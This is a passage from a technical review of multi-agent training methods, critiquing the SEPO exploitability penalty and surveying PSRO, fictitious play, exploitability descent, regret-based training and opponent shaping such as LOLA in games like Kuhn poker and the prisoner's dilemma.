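
Arumugam and colleagues tested both versions in the prisoner's dilemma. With one reward per game, the exploit score stayed at 0.33 ± 0.02 over 100 steps. With round-by-round comparison, it was 0.312 ± 0.011 by step 35. The difference is within the margin of error. They describe 0.33 as matching the base model, but elsewhere they report base scores in this game of 0.625 or 0.703 for Gemma and 5.000 for Qwen.

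### Measuring the penalty in separate games

The paper also states that SEPO measures exploitability separately for each attempt, against a freshly sampled adversary, but the printed algorithm calculates one penalty for all attempts. Separate measurements would differ between attempts and so would not cancel, but they would add only noise.

Suppose that after each game against tit-for-tat, the agent plays another against a constant defector. By chance, it cooperates more with the defector after game A than after game B, so game A gets the larger penalty. The update then discourages what the agent did against tit-for-tat in game A, which had nothing to do with its losses to the defector. The update leaves out the actions that caused those losses. Another time, game B may get the larger penalty, and over many games the effects average out to zero.

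To put this formally, let e_i be the penalty from the separate game and τ_i the agent's actions in the training game. For a given policy, the two are independent, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e_i \nabla \log \pi(\tau_i)\right] = \mathbb{E}[e_i]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(\tau_i)\right] = 0$$

∇ log π(τ_i) is the change in the model's weights that would make those actions more likely. Its average over everything the policy might do is zero, because the probabilities always add up to one. When the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, the noise weakens the payoff signal by making the standard deviation larger.

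### What a working penalty needs

The solution is to train the agent on its games against the adversaries. The agent should play the same adversary several times from the same starting position, for instance with the same cards. The reward for each game should include a penalty for what the adversary gained, and the update should cover the agent's actions in that game. If the agent keeps cooperating with a constant defector in one game and defects in another, the first game gets the larger penalty and the agent's actions in it become less likely. Each action should also get credit for its effects on later rounds.

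In a zero-sum game, this penalty is equivalent to adding the adversary to the training pool with a weight of λ, because whatever the adversary gains, the agent loses. In a general-sum game, the agent can also lower the penalty by hurting the adversary, even if this lowers its own reward. For example, the agent might refuse a deal that gives it 2 points and the adversary 8, even though it would earn nothing without the deal.

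Changing the penalty weight λ may not have the effect the designer intended. With two attempts, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference in reward into advantages of 1 and −1, so, as Gao and colleagues point out, only the sign of the difference matters. Suppose one attempt earns 3 points and lets the adversary gain 0.2, while another earns 2.5 and lets it gain 0.1. After the penalty, the first has the higher reward if λ is below 5, and the second if λ is above 5. Raising λ from 1 to 4 therefore leaves the update unchanged, while raising it from 4 to 6 reverses it.

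In larger groups, the effect of λ depends on how much the payoffs and costs vary. If the standard deviation is 2 for payoffs and 0.1 for exploitability costs, then with a λ of 1 the costs have only a twentieth of the payoffs' influence. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that changing one penalty weight also alters the influence of all the other terms, because all the terms are divided by the same standard deviation. They therefore standardise the payoff and each cost separately before applying the weights, and *GDPO* (2026) also standardises each reward separately. Girgis and colleagues report that this made training more stable and kept costs closer to their limits in a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, but they did not test it in games between agents.

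A drawback of separate standardisation is that it magnifies small differences. If the adversary gains 0.01 in one attempt and 0.02 in another, the penalty is as strong as if it had gained 1 and 2. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses a similar effect in ordinary GRPO. When every attempt at a task fails, a tiny auxiliary reward can determine the whole update because nothing else varies. Conversely, a signal that varies much less than the others has almost no effect. Omitting the standard deviation preserves the balance the designer chose, but the designer then has to put payoffs and costs on sensible scales.

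Some weaknesses appear only across several attempts. One move in rock-paper-scissors doesn't show whether a player is predictable, so an objective that rewards unpredictability has to compare attempts. GRPO handles such rewards badly. Gao and colleagues prove that under GRPO, a bonus for pairs of attempts that differ has no effect with two attempts per group, only a third of its intended weight with four, and three sevenths with eight. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose among four options, GRPO with two attempts always converged on the best single option, however large the bonus.

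The paper's alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each attempt with how much it changes the group's average reward, and it led to a varied policy in the same task. But it would not fix the problem with SEPO's shared penalty, because that penalty comes from separate games and no attempt against the training opponent can change it.

### Results by game

Arumugam and colleagues compared the models before any training, after fine-tuning and after SEPO, with 20 games against each opponent. These are the exploit-pool advantages at the checkpoints they selected, where lower is better:

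| Game | Model | Base | Fine-tuned | SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Gemma | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| | Qwen | 5.000 | 3.125 | 1.250 |
| **Auction** | Gemma | 0.146 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| | Qwen | 0.042 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| **Single-issue negotiation** | Gemma | 0.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 |
| | Qwen | 1.500 | 2.000 | 0.000 |
| **Multi-issue negotiation** | Gemma | 0.063 | 6.031 | 0.141 |
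| | Qwen | 0.781 | 1.719 | 2.031 |
| **Kuhn poker** | Gemma | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | Qwen | 0.705 | 0.347 | 0.000 |

Compared with the base models, SEPO lowered the score in five of the ten configurations, raised it in four and left it unchanged in one. Fine-tuning raised it in five and lowered it in four, so the claim that fine-tuning consistently makes models more exploitable is too strong. Reinforcement learning, which started from the fine-tuned models, lowered their scores in six configurations and raised them in two.

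The scores for the prisoner's dilemma do not fit the formula for e. An adversary can earn at most 5 points a round, 2 more than the fair payoff of 3, so the score should not exceed 2. Yet the base Qwen model has a score of 5.000, which is the difference between the players' payoffs when one always defects and the other always cooperates. Gemma's 0.625 also looks like a difference in payoffs. Over eight rounds against a constant defector, tit-for-tat loses the first round by 5 points and ties the rest, an average loss of 0.625 points a round. The reported score may therefore be the adversary's payoff minus the agent's. If so, Gemma may have played like tit-for-tat from the start, although Arumugam and colleagues write that it did not converge to that strategy.

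Their main table for this game has different figures for Gemma: 0.703 before training, 0.828 after fine-tuning and 0.703 after SEPO. It also lists Gemma's overall scores as positive, while the text describes them all as negative.

The best result is Gemma's in the multi-issue negotiation, where the players divide books, hats and balls that each values privately. Its payoff rose from 6.04 to 10.93. Its exploit score also rose, from 0.06 to 0.14, but with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.05, that small increase could be due to chance. The breakdown rate fell from 0.70 to 0.60, but the fine-tuned model already had a lower rate of 0.56.

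The main text includes only the more favourable negotiation game for each model. An appendix reports the other pairings, in which SEPO left both models more exploitable than before training. Arumugam and colleagues explain that the base Gemma model already had a perfect exploit score in the single-issue game, and that Qwen often failed to put its multi-issue demands in the required format. Qwen's exploit score in the multi-issue game rose to 2.86 by the end of training.

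Even Qwen's score of zero in the single-issue negotiation may not be a good result. If the score is the adversary's payoff minus the agent's, zero means the agent never reached a deal with either adversary, because any deal would have given the adversary at least 7 points and the agent at most 3. Refusing can make sense for an agent that wants a reputation for toughness, but the agent gains nothing by it here because these scripted opponents never lower their demands.

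In the auction, the overall objective was negative for both models at every stage. Arumugam and colleagues blame the adversary that always bids high, against which they claim no Nash equilibrium exists. They confuse an equilibrium with a best response. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if the players can randomise. Against one fixed opponent, the agent only needs a best response, which is easy to find here. Each item is worth 2 or 4 to the agent, and the possible bids are 1, 2 and 3. If the item is worth 4, the agent should match the bid of 3 and get half of the 1-point gain. If it is worth 2, the agent should bid less than 3 and let the opponent overpay.

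This adversary cannot be the cause of the negative scores, because the fine-tuned Gemma model had an exploit score of 0 against it but still scored −1.054 overall.

### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is the best test of SEPO's exploitability term, because exploitability can be calculated exactly in it. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts one chip in the pot and receives a card. The first player can bet another chip or pass. If the first player bets, the second must call or fold. If the first player passes, the second can pass or bet, and the first must call or fold if the second bets. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

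In one equilibrium, the first player always bets with a king and bluffs with a jack a third of the time. With a queen, the first player passes, then calls two thirds of the time if the second player bets. If the first player never bluffed, the second player could safely fold to every bet.

| Model | Stage | Payoff per hand against training pool | Exploit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma** | Base | −0.256 | 0.211 |
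| | Fine-tuned | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | SEPO, step 75 | 0.222 | 0.000 |
| | SEPO, final | 0.249 | 0.000 |
| **Qwen** | Base | 0.033 | 0.705 |
| | Fine-tuned | −0.113 | 0.347 |
| | SEPO, step 75 | −0.267 | 0.000 |
| | SEPO, final | 0.031 | 0.847 |

Gemma's exploit score fell to zero during fine-tuning, not through reinforcement learning. In the fine-tuning data, 45% of the Kuhn poker demonstrations came from a near-equilibrium player. Qwen's score reached zero at step 75, but by the end of training Qwen was more exploitable than its base model. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the increase to the model drifting too far from its fine-tuned version, and they recommend monitoring exploitability throughout training. Using Qwen's final checkpoint instead of the one from step 75 changes the count to four results better than the base models' and five worse.

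They also claim that both models converged to the equilibrium strategy against the adversaries in the pool. But the pool contains only a near-equilibrium player and one that always bets, and an exploitable policy can do well against both. Suppose the agent plays first, bets with every king, never bluffs with a jack, and passes with a queen but then calls any bet. If the always-bet player also calls every bet, the agent wins 2 chips from it with a king, loses 1 with a jack and breaks even with a queen, so it gains an average of a third of a chip per hand. Against a perfect equilibrium player, it loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, no more than a perfect first player would.

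An opponent who knows this policy can do better by folding to every bet and betting only with a king. This opponent wins 1/6 of a chip per hand, three times the value of the game, so the agent's exploitability is 1/9. The pool does not reveal this weakness because neither member exploits the missing bluffs.

An exact best-response calculation would detect it. Softmax, which runs a poker ladder for AI programs, does this calculation for programs that play Kuhn poker. Arumugam and colleagues could have done the same with a sample of their models' choices.

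The overall scores for Kuhn poker also do not match the objective. The collusion and externality weights are both zero in this game, so the fine-tuned Gemma model, with a payoff and exploit score of 0, should have an overall score of 0, but the table lists −0.931.

### The missing payoff-only baseline

Arumugam and colleagues conclude that SEPO reaches equilibria "unreachable by reward-only RL", and that payoff-only methods can do better competitively while being easier to exploit. But they did not train any model for payoff alone, so they have no measurements to support either claim. An improvement over the fine-tuned model could come from the penalty or from practice at the game.

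If the SEPO code matches the printed algorithm, the SEPO runs used payoff-only training, with each action credited for a single round. The results would then show that payoff-only training lowered the exploit score in six of the ten configurations, relative to fine-tuning. This would be evidence against the trade-off the paper describes, but it would be weak because the paper lists only one random seed and the checkpoints were selected.

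Qwen's results in Kuhn poker look most like a trade-off between payoff and low exploitability. Its exploit score and payoff were both lowest at step 75, and both had risen by the end of the run. But two checkpoints from one run cannot show that lowering exploitability caused the loss of payoff, especially if the penalty had no effect on training.

A fair test would train copies of the same fine-tuned model, one with λ_e = 0 and the others with positive weights, using an estimator that includes the games against adversaries in the update. It would then test every copy against adversaries that none of them had faced in training. Arumugam and colleagues define a measure of payoff against unfamiliar opponents but leave it out of their results tables. Their exploit scores come from the same pool that supplies the training penalty.

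## Training against populations of opponents and against regret

The adversaries in SEPO are scripts written in advance, so they miss any weakness the scripts' writer did not think of. Other methods generate opponents during training. They repeatedly search for a policy that beats the agent, then train the agent to handle it. In two-player zero-sum games, several of these methods provably drive exploitability to zero if they can compute exact best responses. Another approach trains the agent for low regret, where regret is how much more reward the agent could have obtained in hindsight.

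### Why self-play can cycle

Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors agent is a best response to the previous version. An agent that always plays rock is followed by one that always plays paper, then one that always plays scissors, and then rock again. Every version beats its predecessor in every round, but each has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible.

Smaller updates do not solve the problem. Suppose an agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.33, 0.43 and 0.23. Against a frozen copy of itself, rock earns −0.2 on average, while paper and scissors earn 0.1 each. If an update adds a tenth of each move's payoff to its probability, the new policy is 0.31, 0.44 and 0.24, and exploitability rises from 0.1 to 0.13. Because the agent always averages 0 against its copy, the update is perpendicular to the policy's deviation from uniform play, so it can only increase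 that deviation. Here each update increases it by about 1.5%, and the policy spirals away from uniform play. The agent's average reward stays at 0 throughout, so the training curve does not show this drift.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, replaces the latest opponent with the average of all earlier ones. At each step, the agent computes a best response to a uniform mixture of the stored policies and adds it to the store. In rock-paper-scissors, if the agent starts with rock and breaks ties by choosing the move it has used less, the first twelve policies are, in order, rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times and paper three times. The exploitability of the average policy is 1/3 after three steps and 1/12 after twelve, although that of each individual policy is still 1.

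Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average converges to an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The proof covers only the average, so anyone deploying such an agent has to keep all its versions and pick one at random before each game. Approximate best responses preserve the guarantee only if their errors shrink to zero over time. Zihan Ding's Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), also notes that the time needed to converge can grow exponentially with the number of actions. The growth is worse in games with many turns, because each complete plan for the game counts as one action.

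### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, weight the stored policies by how much they matter:

1. Play every policy in the population against every other and record the average payoffs.
2. Treat the choice of policy as a game with these payoffs and compute its equilibrium, which is a mixture of the policies.
3. Compute a best response to that mixture.
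4. Add the best response to the population and start again.

In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO starting with only rock first adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between these two moves is always to play paper, and the best response is scissors. Once the population has all three moves, the equilibrium is uniform play, and the process stops because no response earns more than 0. The exploitability of the mixture is 1 for the first two populations and 0 for the third, so a PSRO run can show no drop in exploitability until shortly before it succeeds.

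PSRO with exact best responses always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game. Each best response either gains nothing, which means the current mixture is unexploitable, or is a policy that the population lacks. There are finitely many such policies, so the process must end, but in the worst case the population has to include every possible policy first.

An approximate best response weakens the stopping rule. If the response gains g against the mixture and the true best response would gain up to ε more, the mixture's exploitability could be as high as g + ε. So a search that finds no improvement shows only that exploitability is at most ε. Nobody knows ε for a neural network, and the same problem arises when a trained exploiter fails.

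### Exploitability descent

Exploitability descent, which Edward Lockhart and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains an agent without a population of opponents. At each update, it computes a best response to the agent's current policy, then moves the policy a small step towards higher payoff against that response.

Suppose an agent plays paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. Its worst opponent always plays scissors, which beats paper and loses to rock. Moving a probability of 0.05 from paper to rock lowers the agent's exploitability from 0.25 to 0.15, and a second such step lowers it to 0.10. The worst opponent is then one that always plays paper, so the agent must start moving probability from rock to scissors. The steps must shrink over time for the policy to settle.

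Lockhart and colleagues proved that the exploitability of both the current policy and the average policy converges to zero in two-player zero-sum games. This removes the need to store old versions, but every update requires a new best response. For a language model, that would mean training an exploiter thousands of times. If the response is only approximate, the update also does not target the weaknesses it fails to exploit.

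A related method that needs less compute trains the agent and its opponent together, with much smaller steps for one of them, so that the faster learner stays close to a best response. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, this two-timescale method provably reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games under mild conditions.

### A test in Street Fighter

*Reinforcement Learning* also includes an experiment, first published in 2024, that compares these methods in the fighting game Street Fighter II. Both players control the same character, Ryu, and the agents see only the screen. All the agents learn through the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The simplest method trains two agents against each other's current versions. League training, the most elaborate, adds agents whose job is to find weaknesses in the main ones. For each method, Ding and his co-authors froze the agent with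 the highest rating, trained an exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving, and repeated this with three random seeds:

| Method | Training steps, millions (left, right) | Elo rating (left, right) | Exploiter's win rate (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained only against the game's built-in opponent** | – | – | 0.99, 0.99 |
| **Two current versions** | 46, 46 | 1082, 1164 | 0.96, 0.91 |
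| **Two-timescale** | 51, 46 | 1080, 919 | 0.96, 0.90 |
| **Fictitious self-play** | 262, 244 | 1079, 1150 | 1.00, 0.95 |
| **PSRO** | 176, 161 | 1262, 1517 | 0.97, 0.88 |
| **League training** | 647, 630 | 1682, 1503 | 0.94, 0.94 |

Left and right refer to the agent's side of the screen. A win rate of 0.5 would mean the exploiter had found no advantage, and by that measure every agent is badly exploitable. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and timing low kicks.

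A high Elo rating gave little protection against exploitation. On the left side, league training scored 600 points more than the simplest method, which corresponds to winning about 97% of matches. But the exploiter's win rate against it was only two percentage points lower.

These results do not contradict the proofs, because the experiment did not meet their conditions. Each best response came from a limited training run. The training reward also counted damage to the opponent three times as heavily as damage to the agent, so the agents were not playing a zero-sum game. Both conditions are often unmet in practice, and training a language model would fail to meet at least the first.

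### Language models that write policies

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find best responses in PSRO. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the rules and either the code or a description of the current opponents, and writes a program to beat them. In the simplest version, its first attempt joins the population. In "linear refinement", the model revises a losing program up to ten times. Another version uses AlphaEvolve, which mutates and selects many programs in parallel. Each run has 20 rounds of PSRO.

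One test game was rock-paper-scissors, played in matches of 1,000 throws against 43 programs, most of them from old competitions. Hennes and colleagues report the average score over the 43 programs and the largest average loss to any one of them. They call the second measure within-population exploitability, and it is a lower bound on true exploitability.

| Agent | Average score | Largest loss |
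|---|---|---|
| **AlphaEvolve** | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| **Linear refinement, shown code of the top five opponents** | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| **First attempt, shown descriptions** | 130.2 | 66.7 |
| **First attempt, shown nothing about opponents** | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| **PSRO with a neural network** | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| **Q-learning** | −0.5 | 8.6 |
| **Contextual regret minimiser** | 164.8 | 16.3 |
| **70-billion-parameter language model choosing every move** | 201.0 | 45.8 |

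The last three rows come from an earlier study. Return and safety conflict only among the best agents. The regret minimiser has a higher average and a smaller loss than the first five agents in the table, so they could improve on both. The large language model averages 36 points more than the regret minimiser but loses 30 more to its worst opponent. Q-learning has the smallest loss but earns nothing. The curve resembles the exact one for the single-round game, where the first gains in return add little exploitability and later ones add more.

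With linear refinement, the largest loss averaged 183.2 when Gemini saw only the code of opponents with a substantial share of the equilibrium mixture, compared with 37.7 when it always saw the code of the top five. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the mixture often consisted almost entirely of the newest policy, so the model wrote a narrow counter to it. The same problem makes plain self-play cycle.

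True exploitability is probably much higher than these losses. The program with the best average score, 238.3, combines 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and plays the move that beats the winner of their weighted vote. It randomises only on the first throw and to break ties. An opponent with a copy of the code could therefore predict most of its moves and win most throws, but none of the 43 programs does this.

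In a second game, 100 hands of Leduc poker, better searches improved both measures:

| Agent | Average score | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| **AlphaEvolve** | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| **Linear refinement** | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| **First attempt** | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| **PSRO with a neural network** | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| **Near-exact equilibrium** | 39.8 | 0.0 |

The test pool contained only three opponents: the equilibrium policy, a player that always calls, and one that always folds when it can. The largest losses always came against the equilibrium policy. Small losses to that policy are weak evidence of safety, as with StratFormer and AlphaExploitem. Gemini's weights did not change in either game, so the results concern the programs it wrote, not the effect of reinforcement learning on a model.

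### When self-play stalls

Self-play with language models can also stop making progress. *Breaking the Impasse* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on three conversation games that can end in a win, a loss or a draw. With existing methods, nearly every match soon ended the same way. If every match is a draw, each reward equals the expected reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

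Their remedy, dual-scale evolutionary policy training, keeps a fast and a slow running average of the rewards, b_fast and b_slow, for each role. It intervenes with a strength of

$$\left(1 - \tanh\left|b_{\text{fast}} - b_{\text{slow}}\right|\right)\sqrt{1 - H}$$

where H is the variety of recent outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. The strength is close to 1 when rewards have stopped changing and nearly all the outcomes are the same. The algorithm then compares the most common outcome with the highest value that the fast average has ever reached, and other outcomes with the lowest. If these values are 0.3 and −0.4 and most matches are draws, a draw gets an advantage of −0.3, a rare win 1.4 and a rare loss −0.6.

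Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *GAMESMITH* that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the agent's actions. Here the baseline depends on the outcome, and therefore on those actions, so subtracting it changes what the agent maximises. The agent in effect gets a bonus for rare results.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues report average win rates of 57% in a word game and 32% and 34% in two bargaining games. The best competing methods reached 46%, 21% and 28%. The opponents were three fixed commercial models, and the results varied widely between them. In one bargaining game, the agent won 18% of matches against GPT-5.1 and 44% against Gemini 2.0. Win rates don't measure exploitability, so the agents may have learned more varied play without becoming harder to exploit.

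The scoring also differs from payoff. In that bargaining game, the player with the more valuable inventory wins, so a trade that benefits both sides equally helps neither of them win.

Li and colleagues scaled self-play to 29 families of zero-sum games, most of them written by a language model. They evaluated the trained model on mathematics and other reasoning benchmarks, where self-play raised the average score from 62.5 to 64.9. These scores are little evidence of whether the model is hard to exploit in the games.

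### Regret

An agent's external regret is the score it would have got by playing the best single action every round against the opponent's actual moves, minus the score it did get. Suppose the opponent plays rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice, and the agent wins as many rounds as it loses. Always playing paper would have won five rounds and lost two, so the agent's regret is 3, or 0.3 per round.

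Swap regret allows a different replacement for each action. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors choose the same move as each other in every round and use all three moves equally often. The agent earns 0, and playing any single move throughout would have done no better, so its external regret is 0. But it would have won every round by replacing every rock with paper, every paper with scissors and every scissors with rock, so its swap regret is 1 per round.

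A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round approaches zero over time, whatever the opponent does. The standard example is Hedge, which plays each action with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\eta \times \text{total payoff the action would have earned so far}\right)$$

where η controls how quickly it adapts. With a well-chosen η, its expected regret over T rounds is at most √(2T ln K) for K actions and payoffs between −1 and 1. In 1,000 throws of rock-paper-scissors, that is about 47.

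This limits exploitation. Some fixed move always at least breaks even against the opponent's actual throws, so Hedge's expected total cannot fall below −47, even against an opponent who knows the algorithm. Hedge also exploits simple mistakes. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper would earn 250 on average, so Hedge earns at least 203 on average. Under Ganzfried and Sandholm's stricter standard, an agent would earn nothing here. However, Hedge cannot exploit an opponent who repeats rock, paper and scissors in order, because no single move beats that pattern.

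In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret for both sides also implies a nearly unexploitable pair of average policies. Let x̄ and ȳ be those averages, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the players' regrets per round. The first player's average payoff is at most ε₁ below what its best fixed policy would earn against ȳ. The same holds for the second player with ε₂. Adding the two inequalities cancels the actual payoffs and gives

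$$\max_x u(x, \bar{y}) - \min_y u(\bar{x}, y) \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

where u is the first player's payoff. The left side is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities.

### Training a model for low regret

In *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, Park and Ozdaglar (2026) use regret as the training loss. The model receives the losses that each action would have incurred in earlier rounds and outputs a probability for each action in the next round. They generate random sequences of losses, calculate the model's regret on each sequence, and adjust the weights to reduce the square of that regret.

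For a network with a single simplified attention layer, one setting of the weights provably makes the model behave exactly like Hedge, and the gradient of the loss is zero there. The proof does not show that training reaches this setting, or that no other setting is better. In a test with three actions and 20 rounds, a model trained from random weights came close. On average, moving 2.7% of its probability between actions would have made it match the nearest version of Hedge. Transformers with two and four layers had regrets of about 0.22 per round on sequences with a best action to discover, compared with 0.35 for uniform play.

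For swap regret, Park and Ozdaglar build a network around an algorithm by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour. The algorithm runs one copy of a no-regret learner for each action, and each copy learns what to play in place of its action. The agent then plays the action probabilities that these replacements leave unchanged. Park and Ozdaglar again prove only that the gradient is zero at the right weights. After 20 rounds of a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors, the most a player could gain by replacing one move with another was 0.063 with the trained network, compared with 0.111 for uniform play and 0.062 for the original algorithm. The network's figure was 0.097 before they rescaled the trained weights by a fixed factor.

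Another approach starts from a model that predicts the opponent's next move. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) shows that playing the best response to an accurate prediction leads to no expected regret while the opponent behaves as in the training data. However, such an agent is deterministic, so an adversary can work out its moves and cause high regret. The paper therefore has the agent choose its actions at random, with better actions more likely.

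Randomness is not enough if the predictions are bad, so their algorithm also monitors regret during play. It compares the model's regret with that of a simple predictor that counts past moves and performs much like Hedge. If the model's regret is too much higher, the algorithm switches to the simple predictor for the rest of the game. Mohri and colleagues prove that this gives any prediction model low regret while hardly changing its predictions on the data it was trained for.

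That proof assumes the model can see the whole history. For a context window only half as long as the game, the paper constructs a model that no low-regret model with the same window can closely imitate. A longer window makes close imitation with low regret possible, and regret falls roughly with the square root of the additional length.

In theory, adding the algorithm to a transformer takes four more layers, whatever its size. Mohri and colleagues tested the idea on a three-layer transformer that predicts sequences of 1,024 zeros and ones. The modified model had vanishing regret on sequences unlike its training data and did as well as the original on sequences like that data.

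Neither paper trains a model to converse. In a negotiation, an agent sees only the reply to the offer it made, so its regret is unknown unless someone can simulate how the other side would have replied to different offers.

### Low regret in general-sum games

In general-sum games, low regret does not guarantee a good result. If every player has no external regret, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action in advance. If every player has no swap regret, average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by switching from one action to another whenever they would have played the first. Both kinds of equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium of either kind is mutual defection, which is worse for both players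 than mutual cooperation.

Agents can have low regret in one equilibrium even when a better one exists. In Chicken, two drivers who each swerve 90% of the time are in equilibrium, with an average payoff of −0.1 each. They would average 0 in a correlated equilibrium where a traffic light randomly signals one of them to swerve and the other to go straight.

Repeating the game does not help if regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, the flaw that Powers and Shoham pointed out. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player that always cooperates earns 30. Tit-for-tat cooperates every time, and defecting against those ten moves would have earned 50, so the cooperator's regret is 20. A player that always defects earns only 14 but has no regret, because cooperating against the moves tit-for-tat made in that game would have earned 3. A learner that minimises this regret will therefore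 defect and earn less than half of what it would have earned by cooperating.

PSRO avoids that error because it computes a best response to policies that can react, but it can still lead to defection. If the population starts with only tit-for-tat in the ten-round game, the first best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. The best response to that policy defects from the ninth round, the next from the eighth, and so on. After ten additions, the population's equilibrium is constant defection, and the average payoff has fallen from 3 to 1 per round.

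## Training agents to cooperate with cooperators and resist exploiters

In a social dilemma, agents trained for their own payoff tend to end up with low returns, while agents trained on the sum of both players' payoffs are easy to exploit. Tit-for-tat avoids both outcomes because its behaviour depends on its partner's. It cooperates with cooperators, and a defector never gets more than one defection ahead of it. Opponent shaping, a family of training methods, can produce similar strategies by taking into account how the agent's behaviour changes what its opponent learns or does. The agent can then learn to act so that a selfish opponent gets a higher payoff by cooperating.

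### Why reciprocity works

An opponent who defects while tit-for-tat cooperates wins that round by 5 points to 0. Tit-for-tat then defects until the opponent cooperates again and loses a round 0 to 5. The opponent can therefore never be more than 5 points ahead, however long the game lasts. In *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) prove that tit-for-tat is unbeatable in this sense in symmetric two-player games that are exact potential games. In these games, a single function gives what either player would gain by switching actions. The class includes every symmetric game with two actions per player.

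*Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (Ueda, 2021) shows that in an infinitely repeated potential game, tit-for-tat makes the two players' average payoffs equal, so the opponent can raise its own average only by raising tit-for-tat's as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs in a round add up to 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. The opponent's best average is therefore 3, which it gets by always cooperating.

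Copying the opponent's last move does not work in every game. In rock-paper-scissors, which is not a potential game, a copier loses every round after the first to an opponent who always plays the move that beats its own previous one. Mistakes are also a problem for tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident, they take turns defecting from then on, and their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5. It is also harder to punish the player who defected when there are more than two players, so *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) considers only two-player games.

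In most games, no action is labelled "cooperate", so an agent has to learn what cooperation means. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich trained one cooperative policy and one defecting policy, then had the agent switch between them according to what its opponent did. This works, but the designer has to build in the reciprocity.

### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found a way for agents to learn reciprocity. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. Their method, LOLA, instead maximises the return the agent would get after the opponent's next update:

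$$V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2) \approx V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2) + \Delta\theta_2 \cdot \nabla_{\theta_2} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

Here V₁ is the agent's expected return, θ₁ and θ₂ are the agent's and opponent's weights, and Δθ₂ is the opponent's next update. LOLA assumes this update will be a small step towards a higher return for the opponent. The size and direction of that step depend on θ₁, so the agent can influence them.

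For example, suppose one of the agent's weights controls how often it forgives a defection. If the agent forgives more often, the opponent gains more by defecting, so the opponent's next update makes defection more likely and the agent's return falls. Unlike an ordinary learner, LOLA takes this effect into account, so training pushes the agent towards retaliation.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 a round and mutual defection −2. The average payoffs were as follows:

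| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Two ordinary learners** | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| **LOLA against an ordinary learner** | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| **Two LOLA agents** | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| **LOLA against second-order LOLA** | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Pairs of LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat. Against an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent took the larger share of the gains, but both players did better than two ordinary learners. Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent uses LOLA and tries to exploit this. It failed against a LOLA agent, and both players did worse than two LOLA agents. Foerster and colleagues caution that they tried only exploiters that learn by following gradients, and that a broader search might find a way to exploit LOLA. They also tested exploitation only while the agent was learning, whereas a trained exploiter attacks a frozen agent.

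When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. This can drive the agents away from stable outcomes. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) mixes LOLA with a more cautious update that anticipates the opponent's next step but does not try to influence it. *COLA* instead looks for updates that are consistent with each other when both agents shape. According to Piche and colleagues, LOLA is also impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters.

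*LOQA* (2024) assumes that the opponent is more likely to choose actions from which it expects a higher return, instead of simulating the opponent's update as earlier methods did. The agent's later behaviour affects those returns, so the agent can make some of the opponent's actions more attractive than others. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) makes the same assumption and reduces opponent shaping to one extra term in the ordinary update.

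### The Advantage Alignment update

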